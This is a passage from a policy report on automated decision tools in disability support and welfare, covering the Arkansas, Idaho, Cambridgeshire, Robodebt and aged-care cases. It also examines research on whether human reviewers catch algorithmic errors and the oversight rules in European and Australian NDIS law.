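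DHS defended the change by saying that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism and that many people had gained hours. But Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reported that 47% of participants had their hours cut. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017) reported that seven people who later sued had lost an average of 43% of their hours, and that they had gone without meals and sat in their own waste. Legal Aid represented the seven, who had all been receiving between 40 and 56 hours a week, so their average loss is not typical of the roughly 8,000 participants.

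The first lawsuit, in federal court, exposed a fault in the software. Ethel Jacobs was 90, had advanced dementia and used a feeding tube, and the new system had cut her care from 46 hours a week to 35. During the trial her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked the algorithm's inventor, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, to work out her group from her assessment. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had put her in the wrong group.

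The software supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. Fries later estimated that this had disadvantaged about 19% of participants, though he considered the choice between versions a close call and would not call it an error. A separate mistake in coding cerebral palsy produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours. The supplier accepted responsibility for the coding mistake.

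No assessor could have found either fault by looking at a completed questionnaire. But a nurse could see that Jacobs needed more than 35 hours without knowing about the missing diabetes code, and under the old system could have given her 46. Under the new system, De Liban said, nurses told people that the computer had decided. Fries said he had advised Arkansas to phase in the changes and leave staff some room to adjust the results, but that officials had not listened.

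The state may not have been free to follow this advice. In 2018 a federal Medicaid official told it in an email that nurses could not use discretion to allocate hours, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Responsibility was therefore divided among the supplier that wrote the code, the state agency that adopted it and the federal agency that had insisted on an objective tool, while the only official who met Jacobs had no say over her hours.

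Appeals did little to expose the coding faults. By De Liban's count, 196 people appealed before the federal ruling and nine won. Most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who relied on procedural points. Someone with cerebral palsy could hardly have argued that the software had miscoded the condition, because even the department did not know. Some officials still suggested in internal emails that people who had not appealed had given up their right to correction. A colleague then argued for compensating them.

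After a three-day trial, Judge D. Price Marshall ordered DHS to restore Jacobs's hours until it gave her specific written reasons for a reduction. The order covered only her case, but the department promised to correct its notices for everyone. It then revised the notices and resumed using the algorithm. The right to reasons helped Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, contest a cut from 56 hours a week to 32, but it did not keep her care stable. She got her hours back after the ruling, lost them again under the new notices and had them restored while she appealed.

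In the second lawsuit, Bradley Ledgerwood, a city councillor with cerebral palsy, and six others argued in state court that DHS had adopted the RUGs algorithm without telling the public enough about it. In February 2017 Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the department from using the algorithm to reduce the seven plaintiffs' hours. The state's supreme court upheld his order later that year. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the court agreed that the cuts threatened irreparable harm and that people did not have to finish the department's own appeal process before suing.

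In May 2018 Griffen ruled that DHS had not given proper notice of the nature and significance of the change. He barred it from using RUGs to allocate anyone's hours until it adopted the rule correctly. His earlier order had protected seven people for 15 months, during which DHS could still use the algorithm for thousands of others.

DHS responded with an emergency rule. Griffen blocked that too and held the department in contempt, but the supreme court reversed the contempt finding because the emergency rule had not broken the express terms of his order, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). By then DHS had adopted a permanent rule, in force from 1 October 2018, and Griffen had accepted that it followed the proper procedure. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019), the Arkansas Supreme Court therefore dismissed the remaining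 appeal as moot, meaning that no live dispute was left to decide. The Ledgerwood rulings settled how the state had to introduce a formula, but not how much care the formula should give a person with quadriplegia.

On 1 January 2019, Arkansas replaced RUGs with another tool, the Arkansas Independent Assessment. A nurse from the company Optum asks the questions, an algorithm sorts people into tiers that determine their eligibility, and a state nurse writes a plan that allocates services. The change put a state employee back into the process, but people again lost care and sued.

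The plaintiffs in *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, alleged that Jacqueline Dearmore's care was cut from 143 hours a month to 103, and that her notice neither mentioned a reduction nor gave a reason for one. They also alleged that Ginger Elder had been getting about 30 hours a week when the department found her ineligible, and that she then went without care for two months, even though her timely appeal should have kept it going until a hearing.

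The plaintiffs blamed the way DHS had set up its computer system, which ended or reduced services automatically within ten days of a notice. To keep services going during an appeal, staff in several units had to enter information by hand, which took at least three business days, and no one checked that every unit had done its part. The plaintiffs counted at least 30 people who had appealed in time and lost care anyway. DHS conceded that the interruptions in the three plaintiffs' cases were mistakes, according to Midpage's case summary, *Ginger Elder v. Cindy Gillespie* (2022). The federal appeals court let the lawsuit proceed and held that people have a clearly established right to specific notice of a reduction.

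### England: a formula as a starting point

English councils assess what help a disabled adult needs and set a personal budget to pay for it. By 2012 almost all of them were using or trying out a resource allocation system, a formula that converts assessment results into a sum of money. The UK Supreme Court case *R (on the application of KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012) concerned how far a council could rely on such a formula.

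Cambridgeshire accepted that KM's needs were "critical". Its formula produced a maximum of £61,000 a year, which the council raised to about £85,000 using a second calculation for people with unusually high needs. An independent expert had put the cost of meeting his needs at £157,000. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, KM argued that the council had either failed to give adequate reasons or reached an irrational figure.

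KM lost his case against Cambridgeshire County Council. Legal Action Group's case summary, *R (KM) v Cambridgeshire CC*, says the court held that a council may lawfully use a formula to guide its assessment of a person's support budget. The formula's figure was a starting point, and the council still had to consider whether that amount would meet the person's needs. In an invented example, a formula produces £30,000 for a woman whose washing, meals and night-time help would cost £38,000. The council may not settle on £30,000 just because the formula produced it. It has to raise the sum or show how the smaller amount will buy the help she needs.

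The charity Disability Rights UK welcomed the judgment even though the disabled man had lost. In *Councils told to do their sums properly* (2012), it took the ruling to mean that councils must be open about their calculations and cannot set a budget by the formula alone.

The result was less encouraging for KM himself. The case note *KM, Regina (on The Application of) v Cambridgeshire County Council* records that the council had presented its reasoning badly, but the court accepted its later explanations. If the council had explained the figure properly at the outset, KM could have better judged his chances before deciding whether to sue. Because this was judicial review, the judges considered whether the council had acted lawfully. They did not choose between £85,000 and £157,000, and the £72,000 difference remained.

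Cambridgeshire was still in a better position than Arkansas in that its staff could exceed the formula's maximum, and they did so by about £24,000. After the ruling, councils could keep their formulas as long as someone compared the result with the person's needs.

### Robodebt: an average treated as a fact

Australia's Robodebt scheme recovered alleged overpayments of welfare benefits. It did not set support budgets, but it led to the country's main recommendations on automated decisions. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared people's annual income in tax office records with the income they had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the program divided the annual income by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

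An example with simplified, invented rules shows the problem. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $300. A man earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefit. He then loses his job, earns nothing and correctly receives $600 in each of the next 13 fortnights.

His annual income is $26,000, so the program treats him as having earned $1,000 every fortnight. His benefit would then have been $250, which is $350 less than he received. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to an overpayment of $4,550. The tax record and the division are correct, but he owes nothing, because the law based his payment on what he earned in each fortnight and the average does not show that.

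*Automated decision-making*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee report, counts automated fact-finding as a form of automated decision-making. This matters because, as Robodebt showed, an official can apply the benefit rules correctly to an invented fortnightly income and still issue a false debt notice.

The agency had once carried out a human check that could have prevented many of these debts. Before Robodebt, staff who saw a mismatch could ask an employer for payroll records. Under the scheme, that work fell largely to the recipient, who might have to find payslips from a job that ended years earlier.

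Officials had also been warned about the averaging rule itself. Government lawyers raised doubts about it before the scheme began, and from 2017 members of the administrative appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average did not prove a debt. The agency could cancel those debts and keep pursuing everyone else's. It stopped using averaging as the sole basis for a debt only in late 2019, under pressure from a Federal Court case in which the government conceded that it could not defend the debt.

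A royal commission, an inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, Commissioner Catherine Holmes recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions generally, and a new or expanded statutory body to audit them. Under the framework, people would have a clear way to seek review, and departments would explain on their websites how they used automation. The government agreed to consider the framework, which did not commit it to adopting one.

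Progress has been slow. By May 2026 the Attorney-General's Department had issued a consultation paper on the government's use of automated decisions, according to the *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the federal privacy regulator. On 21 July 2026, three years after the commission reported, Pollock (2026) wrote in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* that the government had yet to develop the framework. The Attorney-General will lead the work, with the stated aim of fair, accurate and transparent decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

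Parliament has allowed computer programs to make some NDIS decisions without waiting for this framework, so for now participants must rely on whatever safeguards the NDIS Act contains.

### Aged care: an assessor who had to accept the result

Brennan and colleagues describe a home-care funding tool, the Integrated Assessment Tool, whose result assessors could not override. It has been mandatory since November 2025. Of the five systems, it is the closest to what NDIA managers have described for new framework plans.

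Suppose an assessor visits a man who answers questions about cooking confidently but twice leaves the gas on while she is there. She can record this if the form has a suitable question. If it does not, or if the answer carries little weight, she cannot change the funding level even though she saw the risk herself. Arkansas nurses had the same problem with Jacobs.

Older people and their families have had to ask for a review to get a result changed, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman has investigated the tool. The Senate has passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but the House of Representatives must also agree for the bill to become law. An override would help the man with the gas stove at the first visit, without him having to dispute the result.

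### Which failures a human check could have cured

The table separates errors that a person checking one case could have corrected from those that needed authority over the whole system.

| System | Main failures | What a check of one case could fix | What needed wider authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bad data, secrecy, missing authority | A budget too small for that participant | Amounts worked out from faulty records |
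| Arkansas, RUGs | Coding faults, secrecy, missing authority | Hours that plainly fell short of a person's needs | Software faults affecting hundreds of people |
| Cambridgeshire | Poorly explained reasons | A sum too small to buy the necessary help | The formula's fixed maximum |
| Robodebt | A rule with no basis in law | A debt that payslips disproved | The decision to use averaging |
| Aged-care tool | Missing authority | A funding level too low for that person | The ban on overrides |

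Idaho offers the best evidence that human review works, because reviewers there raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. It also shows that an agency may learn little from its reviewers. Each increase indicated that the formula had set someone's budget too low, but the correction stayed in that participant's file, much as the tribunal's Robodebt rulings stayed in individual files.

Secrecy made the other faults last longer. The Arkansas coding error surfaced when an expert recalculated one woman's result in a courtroom. The department could have done a similar check in an afternoon before the system went live, by having someone who understood the algorithm sort some assessments by hand and compare the results with the software's. That check would not have shown whether 35 hours was enough for Jacobs, because someone had to compare the hours with her actual day, including who would feed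 her while her son was at work.

The American courts mainly required better notices and proper procedure, so an agency can keep using a harsh formula if it explains it clearly and adopts it lawfully. Opponents of stronger remedies argue, with some force, that elected governments should decide how much care to fund and that judges are poorly placed to set hours. But a government that makes cuts to save money should say so and defend the amounts in public. Otherwise a person who loses help may spend months looking for a mistake in her assessment when the cut was a policy choice.

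The most valuable orders for the people in these cases were often the temporary ones that kept their support in place during the dispute. Idaho participants went back to their earlier budgets while the case continued. Elder also had a right to continued care, but she went two months without it because the computer stopped services unless staff intervened. DHS could have reversed that default by continuing existing services until an employee confirmed that no appeal had been filed by the deadline. Elder would then have kept her care even if staff missed a step, at some expense to the state.

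## When a human reviewer catches a tool's errors

Idaho's reviewers raised most of the budgets they reconsidered, but someone had already questioned those budgets. A person who checks every output before it takes effect has a harder job, because most outputs are right and nobody has pointed out the wrong ones. Agencies often present this check as their main safeguard, as NDIA officials did for draft budgets produced by machine learning. It protects participants only if delegates notice bad recommendations and leave good ones alone. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly in people outside disability services.

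### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), the best-known objection, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that rely on people to oversee algorithms. It was written before chatbots were common in offices.

Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a rule an agency can get around by having someone click "approve". Fourteen emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green argued that even the stricter versions assume abilities people often lack. In most of the research he reviewed, people were poor at judging whether an algorithm was right, so they followed bad advice and overrode good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, often overrode recommendations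 to release defendants before trial. They also tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

Green thought reviewers miss errors partly because of the task they are given. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts something better than staff can, and then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. Spotting them can be harder than making the prediction from scratch.

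He also argued that oversight policies misplace blame. When a policy requires a person to oversee the tool, that person becomes the obvious one to blame if something goes wrong, even though managers chose the tool and a supplier built it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A delegate who approves a computer-generated budget could similarly be blamed for the tool's errors.

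Green wanted agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human checks work, and to get public approval before using it. This would have suited Idaho, where reviewers of individual files could not have repaired the data behind the formula. It helps less when an assessor enters a wrong score for one participant, because someone has to notice that particular mistake. Green acknowledged that reviewers can succeed, noting that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had overridden many of an algorithm's errors.

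### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias can make a person act on a wrong output. A delegate might approve the 22 hours of support a week that a tool recommended, although the file contains a therapist's report of falls every night. It can also make a person miss a problem that the tool did not flag. A supervisor might overlook a choking incident because the software that screens shift notes did not pick it up.

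The recent experiment closest to disability support involved caseworkers who help people in Los Angeles apply for public benefits. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (*LLMs in social services*, 2026) asked 125 of them 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 worked unaided. The other 94 saw a suggested answer, written to look like a chatbot's, beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many of these suggestions were wrong.

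Caseworkers without suggestions got 49% of the questions right on average. Those who saw the best suggestions, with no more than two wrong answers among the 45, scored 27 percentage points higher. Even the worst suggestions, with 12 to 21 wrong answers, raised the average score by 8 points.

But wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate on the questions they appeared beside. On the 35 questions that some caseworkers had seen with a wrong suggestion, unaided caseworkers were right 38% of the time, and those who saw the wrong suggestion were right just under 20% of the time. Accuracy on the easy questions fell by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers gave wrong answers to questions they would probably have got right without the suggestion. Caseworkers were also almost unable to judge how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and true accuracy was 0.04, where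 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

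Expertise in the subject helps more, but experts still miss many errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

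All three experiments differ from an agency's daily work in ways that could bias the results in either direction. The researchers planted errors in up to half of the cases, and reviewers who see errors that often may be more alert than a delegate who sees one in every twenty cases. But nobody in the experiments could phone the person concerned, and no real person would suffer from a careless answer.

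### Rejecting good advice

The Los Angeles caseworkers also rejected correct suggestions. On the same 35 questions, those who saw the right answer chose it only 73% of the time. Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers scored 65% on the hardest questions. Raising the chatbot's accuracy above about 80% brought smaller and smaller gains, which Gosciak and colleagues attribute to a lack of trust.

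In an NDIS office, the same distrust could lead a delegate to cut a correct overnight allowance because it looked generous. The participant would then lose help because of the human check. An agency that worries only about staff who defer to the tool will miss this kind of harm. Warnings about the tool's mistakes can make it worse, because they can also reduce trust in accurate advice.

Overrides can also pull a program away from its purpose. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an employment service whose algorithm recommends training for jobseekers while local staff make the final choice. In the paper's simulations, staff who could change only a limited number of recommendations still significantly affected the overall results. This effect can be good or bad. In disability support, delegates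 in one region might regularly add overnight help while those in another regularly remove it, and the agency may not have intended either pattern. Reviewers need to know what the program is for as well as how the tool works.

### When staff and an algorithm did better together

The strongest recent evidence for combining people and algorithms comes from child protection in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which these teams could see an algorithm's score for some families but not others. The score, from 1 to 20, predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years.

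The trial covered 4,681 children and ran for 17 months from November 2020. The researchers used hospital records to look for later harm, combining six measures, including injuries and emergency admissions, into one index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose teams could see the score (p = 0.046). Injury admissions were 21% lower, though the evidence for that result was weaker (p = 0.068). The number of investigations did not rise, so the teams seem to have made better choices about which families to visit.

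They did not do this by following the score, since high-scoring children were no more likely to be investigated than before. The algorithm summarised a family's history with the agency but did not account for the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. Grimon and Mills found signs in the teams' notes that having the score freed workers to think about what had changed in the family. The workers' training had included the example of a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, who needed an investigation whatever the score.

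The trial compared teams that had the tool with teams that did not. It had no group in which the algorithm decided cases alone, which would have been illegal and impractical, so the claim that people improved on the algorithm rests on the researchers' simulations. Still, the trial measured children's health in a working agency, which makes it more useful evidence than a quiz. The design of the tool may also have mattered. A team given a score of 17 still has to make the decision, whereas a delegate given a draft budget of 22 hours a week can simply approve it.

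### Counting errors before and after review

A simple formula shows when a human check reduces mistakes:

Errors after review = N[e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f]

N is the number of cases, and e is the share in which the tool is wrong. The reviewer corrects a share d of those errors and wrongly changes a share f of the outputs that were right. The first part of the formula is the number of errors the reviewer leaves uncorrected, and the second is the number the reviewer creates.

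In this invented example, a tool produces 1,000 budgets and gets 5% of them wrong. The table compares a reviewer who corrects 30% of the tool's errors with one who corrects 80%. Both reviewers also wrongly change 2% of the correct budgets.

| | d = 30% | d = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors before review | 50 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 15 | 40 |
| Errors missed | 35 | 10 |
| Correct budgets wrongly changed | 19 | 19 |
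| Errors after review | 54 | 29 |

The less alert reviewer leaves more wrong budgets than there would have been without any review. She makes unnecessary changes to 2% of the 950 correct budgets, which adds 19 errors, and there are only 50 wrong budgets for her to correct. With these figures, a reviewer has to catch more than 38% of the original errors to reduce the number of wrong budgets.

Judged by the total number of errors, human review becomes harder to justify as the tool improves. If the tool got only 1% of 1,000 budgets wrong, 10 would be wrong and 990 correct. A reviewer who wrongly changed 2% of the correct budgets would create about 20 new errors, so her review would increase the total even if she caught all 10 of the tool's errors.

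The Los Angeles experiment gives rough values of d and f for real people. On the 35 questions where some suggestions were wrong, d was just under 20% and f was about 27%. If a tool made errors in 5% of 1,000 cases, review at these rates would increase the number of errors from 50 to almost 300. This estimate is far too pessimistic for a delegate working on familiar decisions, because the questions were chosen for their difficulty and covered rules that many of the caseworkers did not know well. But it shows why an agency should measure d and f for its own staff instead of assuming they are good enough.

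The formula gives every error the same weight, but some errors affect participants more than others. If each of the less alert reviewer's 15 corrections restores 8 hours of help a week, and each of her 19 mistakes removes 1 hour, participants gain 120 hours a week and lose 19. The check is then worthwhile even though errors rise from 50 to 54. An agency could count the hours of support wrongly given or withheld as well as the number of wrong budgets, and direct its reviewers to the decisions where a mistake would be most dangerous.

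### Override rates and planted errors

Agencies can easily count how often staff change a tool's output, but a low number doesn't show that the tool works well, because reviewers may miss errors. Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 budgets and change 20 of them, an override rate of 2%. In the first office, the tool made 20 errors and the reviewer corrected them all. In the second, it made 200 errors and the reviewer corrected 20, leaving 180 people with the wrong budget.

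Some regulators see a low override rate as a sign that nobody is really checking. Green points out that under European and British guidance, a decision counts as fully automated if staff agree with the tool too often. The rate can show how heavily staff rely on the tool, but not whether they are right to. Setting a target for overrides would be even worse, because staff could meet it by changing correct budgets.

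An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some. It could take old files on which experienced staff agree about the right result, change one entry in each, and mix the altered files into reviewers' ordinary work. It might delete the overnight help from one file and change "daily" to "weekly" in another. The agency then counts how many of the changes reviewers correct, and stops every test file before it can affect anyone's support. It can also mix in unaltered files with agreed results to measure how often reviewers change something that was right.

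Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the share that reviewers catch. If they catch 30 out of 100, the true share is probably between 21% and 40%, but if they catch 3 out of 10, it could be below 10% or above 60%. The planted errors should also resemble the tool's real ones, because almost anyone would notice an error as obvious as a $24 million budget.

A second team can estimate the tool's own error rate by working through a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output. The agency then has all the values in the formula. This second review takes staff time, but without it an agency can't tell whether its human check does more good than harm.

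Testing reviewers once, at launch, is not enough, because people's habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits. It also distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "over the loop", who sets the aims and reviews overall performance. The person over the loop should be responsible for planting errors to test reviewers, and needs enough authority to change the tool or withdraw it if the results are bad.

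Such tests work for mistakes that experts agree on, such as a wrong entry or an ignored report. They are much less useful where two good delegates could reasonably disagree about whether a woman needs 28 or 30 hours. They also will not reveal a badly placed threshold if the reviewers and the experts who prepared the files all accept it without question.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer who has no authority to change a tool's output cannot correct its errors, however alert she is. If NDIA delegates may only accept an assessment or ask for another one, d is zero for every error in the formula itself, and better training will not raise it. Aged-care assessors are in the same position with every funding level their tool produces.

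The reviewer also needs information that the tool did not use. The Colorado teams had the new allegation, and Arkansas nurses had met the people whose hours they set. A delegate who sees only the needs report can check that the sums follow from it, but can't tell that the participant was having an unusually good day when the assessor visited. A phone call to the participant, or to someone who supports him, would often be more useful than a longer explanation of the algorithm. *From model failure to system harm*, an article on AI safety in health care, describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce that loss.

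Checking takes time, and agencies often buy software to save time. A delegate who must approve 40 plans in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has about 11 minutes for each, with no breaks. That may be enough to confirm that a form is complete, but not to read three specialist reports and ring the participant's sister. When an agency estimates the hours a tool will save, it should subtract the hours that proper checking will take.

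An agency can make reviewers more competent through the way it presents the tool's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another preprint, reports a trial with 72 doctors who had trained in AI and could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the ratings of three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the wide interval means the true benefit could be small, and the rating will mislead reviewers whenever the other models make the same mistake as the chatbot.

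An easier method is to ask reviewers for their own judgement first. A delegate could read the file, write down roughly how many hours she expects, and only then see the calculated figure. If she expected 35 hours and the tool gives 22, she has a reason to look again. She would not have had that reason if she had seen the tool's figure first. Green cites research in which people used algorithmic advice better after making a preliminary decision, although he doubts that any such measure can fully solve the problem.

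Finally, disagreeing with the tool must not bring the reviewer penalties or extra work. The Colorado workers faced no professional consequences for ignoring the score. Agencies can discourage disagreement without banning it, for example by requiring a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, as Allegheny County did. Such a rule is reasonable because overrides can be careless or biased. But if approving a budget takes one click and changing it takes a page of text, a busy delegate will approve more budgets than she should. Agencies would remove most of that pressure by asking for a sentence of reasons in both cases and sending a random sample of both to a supervisor.

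### What European law counts as human involvement

European privacy law gives people extra rights when no human really takes part in a decision about them, so it has had to define what taking part means. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, for contracts that require such a decision, and for decisions that another law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

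The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by adding a nominal human review. Europe's privacy regulators tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan because of a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract.

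The court reasoned that if only the lender had made a decision, the person would have had to ask the lender how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, which the lender could not explain. The same reasoning could apply to a European city whose software calculates hours of home care. If an official confirms the software's figure in nearly every case, the calculation may count as the decision, and the city would need one of the exceptions to justify it. The court did not say how often a reviewer must depart from a score to avoid this result.

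The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so it is still solely automated if an official approves whatever appears on the screen. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to predict things such as a person's health or behaviour.

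The new law, in force since 5 February 2026, is also more permissive. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes it as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. People must be told about an automated decision and be able to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restrictions largely survive for disability support, because the law still limits significant automated decisions that use health data. An English council could not let software set a disabled woman's budget from her medical records unless she explicitly consented or the council met strict legal conditions, including a substantial public interest.

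In practice, there is still no settled view of how much a person must do before their involvement is "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, updated its draft guidance in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The ICO's accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organisations have applied the idea inconsistently.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits and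 services, those used to choose job applicants, and some that allocate tasks to workers or monitor them.

These duties do not yet apply to benefits or employment systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027, with a grace period for some systems already in use.

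Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act cover most of what a reviewer needs, including the authority to reject a tool's output. They do less to ensure that the review works, since neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The Act may also not cover the kind of tool that caused the harm in Idaho, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply even to a simple formula.

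## Who is responsible in law when a computer takes an NDIS decision

Australia's Parliament has let computer programs make some NDIS decisions without a human and has made the NDIA's chief executive legally responsible for those decisions. Australia has no general equivalent of Europe's rules on solely automated decisions.

The authority for a computer to take NDIS decisions comes from Act No. 66 of 2026, the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act. It became law on 20 August 2026, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Introduction into parliament*. Its automation provisions, which add sections 59B to 59E to the main NDIS Act, took effect on 27 August, according to the start dates the Parliamentary Library listed.

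The fullest public explanation of these sections is the explanatory memorandum that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing wrote for members of parliament. It predates the Senate's last changes to the Bill but covers a change to automation that the House of Representatives made in July. The department's summary of the later amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists no amendments about automation.

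### Why a computer needs legal authority

An Act of Parliament normally gives the holder of an office the power to make a decision. If neither that person nor a delegate thinks about a case, it is uncertain whether anyone has made a decision.

The Full Federal Court faced this problem in 2018 in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*. The tax office had sent Pintarich a computer-generated letter giving a sum that would settle his debt, including interest. He paid it. The tax office later demanded more interest and argued that no official had decided to waive it. Two of the three judges agreed. They held that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion in their own mind as well as communicate it, and that the officer who filled in the letter's template had not reached one about waiving the interest.

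The third judge, Duncan Kerr, disagreed. *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) quotes his remark that complex decisions made without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional". If a decision counts in law only when a person has thought about it, an agency makes fewer legally recognised decisions as it automates more.

The majority's reasoning could have caused problems in the NDIS. If a program rejected a man's claim for a wheelchair repair and no official had considered it, the NDIA could have argued that there was no decision for him to appeal. It could also have argued that it had never agreed to pay for a repair that a program approved by mistake.

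Neither argument succeeds under section 59B(5), which treats a program's action as the chief executive's own for all purposes. The man has the same rights of review as if an official had refused his claim. An approval also stands unless the chief executive uses a separate power to replace it.

Parliament was partly authorising an existing practice. Computers already helped the agency process many of its claims, which number more than 660,000 a day according to the department's memorandum. The stated purpose of the new provisions is to give this use of computers express legal authority.

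### What the chief executive must do personally

Under section 59B, the chief executive may arrange in writing for computer programs to take "administrative action" under the chief executive's oversight. This includes making all or part of a decision, refusing to make one, and doing related work such as sending a notice. An arrangement does not oblige anyone to use the program, and the chief executive can still decide a case personally.

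The Act does not prescribe what the written arrangement must look like, but the department expects it to name at least the provisions being automated and the officials who would ordinarily do the work. The arrangement is an internal document, while a public statement on the NDIA's website lists the provisions. A participant could learn from the statement that computer programs decide claims under section 45A, but it need not name the software or its supplier, or report how well the software performed in tests.

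Section 202(2A) bars the chief executive from delegating the automation powers, and the department says these are the only powers with such an express ban. This makes it easy to identify who authorised a program, and a chief executive cannot later claim that a branch manager or a software supplier did it.

Oversight is harder to concentrate in one person. If programs decided all 660,000 daily claims and got one in a thousand wrong (an invented rate), they would make 660 errors a day. A chief executive who spent eight hours a day only on those errors would have about 44 seconds for each one. In practice, the chief executive has to rely on staff to test the programs, sample their decisions and report what they find. The department says the agency will carry out independent assurance and audits, and that its internal auditors will examine automation in the next financial year.

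The law therefore makes clear who had authority over a decision. It does less to ensure that this person can explain a particular refusal or faces any consequence for a bad one. The department describes no penalty, in its account of these sections, for a chief executive who supervises a program poorly. Legal responsibility here mostly means that the NDIA has to defend or correct the decision.

### Which decisions the law opens to programs

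Section 59C lists four provisions of the NDIS Act for automation.

| Section | Subject | Use the department described |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | Contents of an old framework plan | Sorting supports into standard groups |
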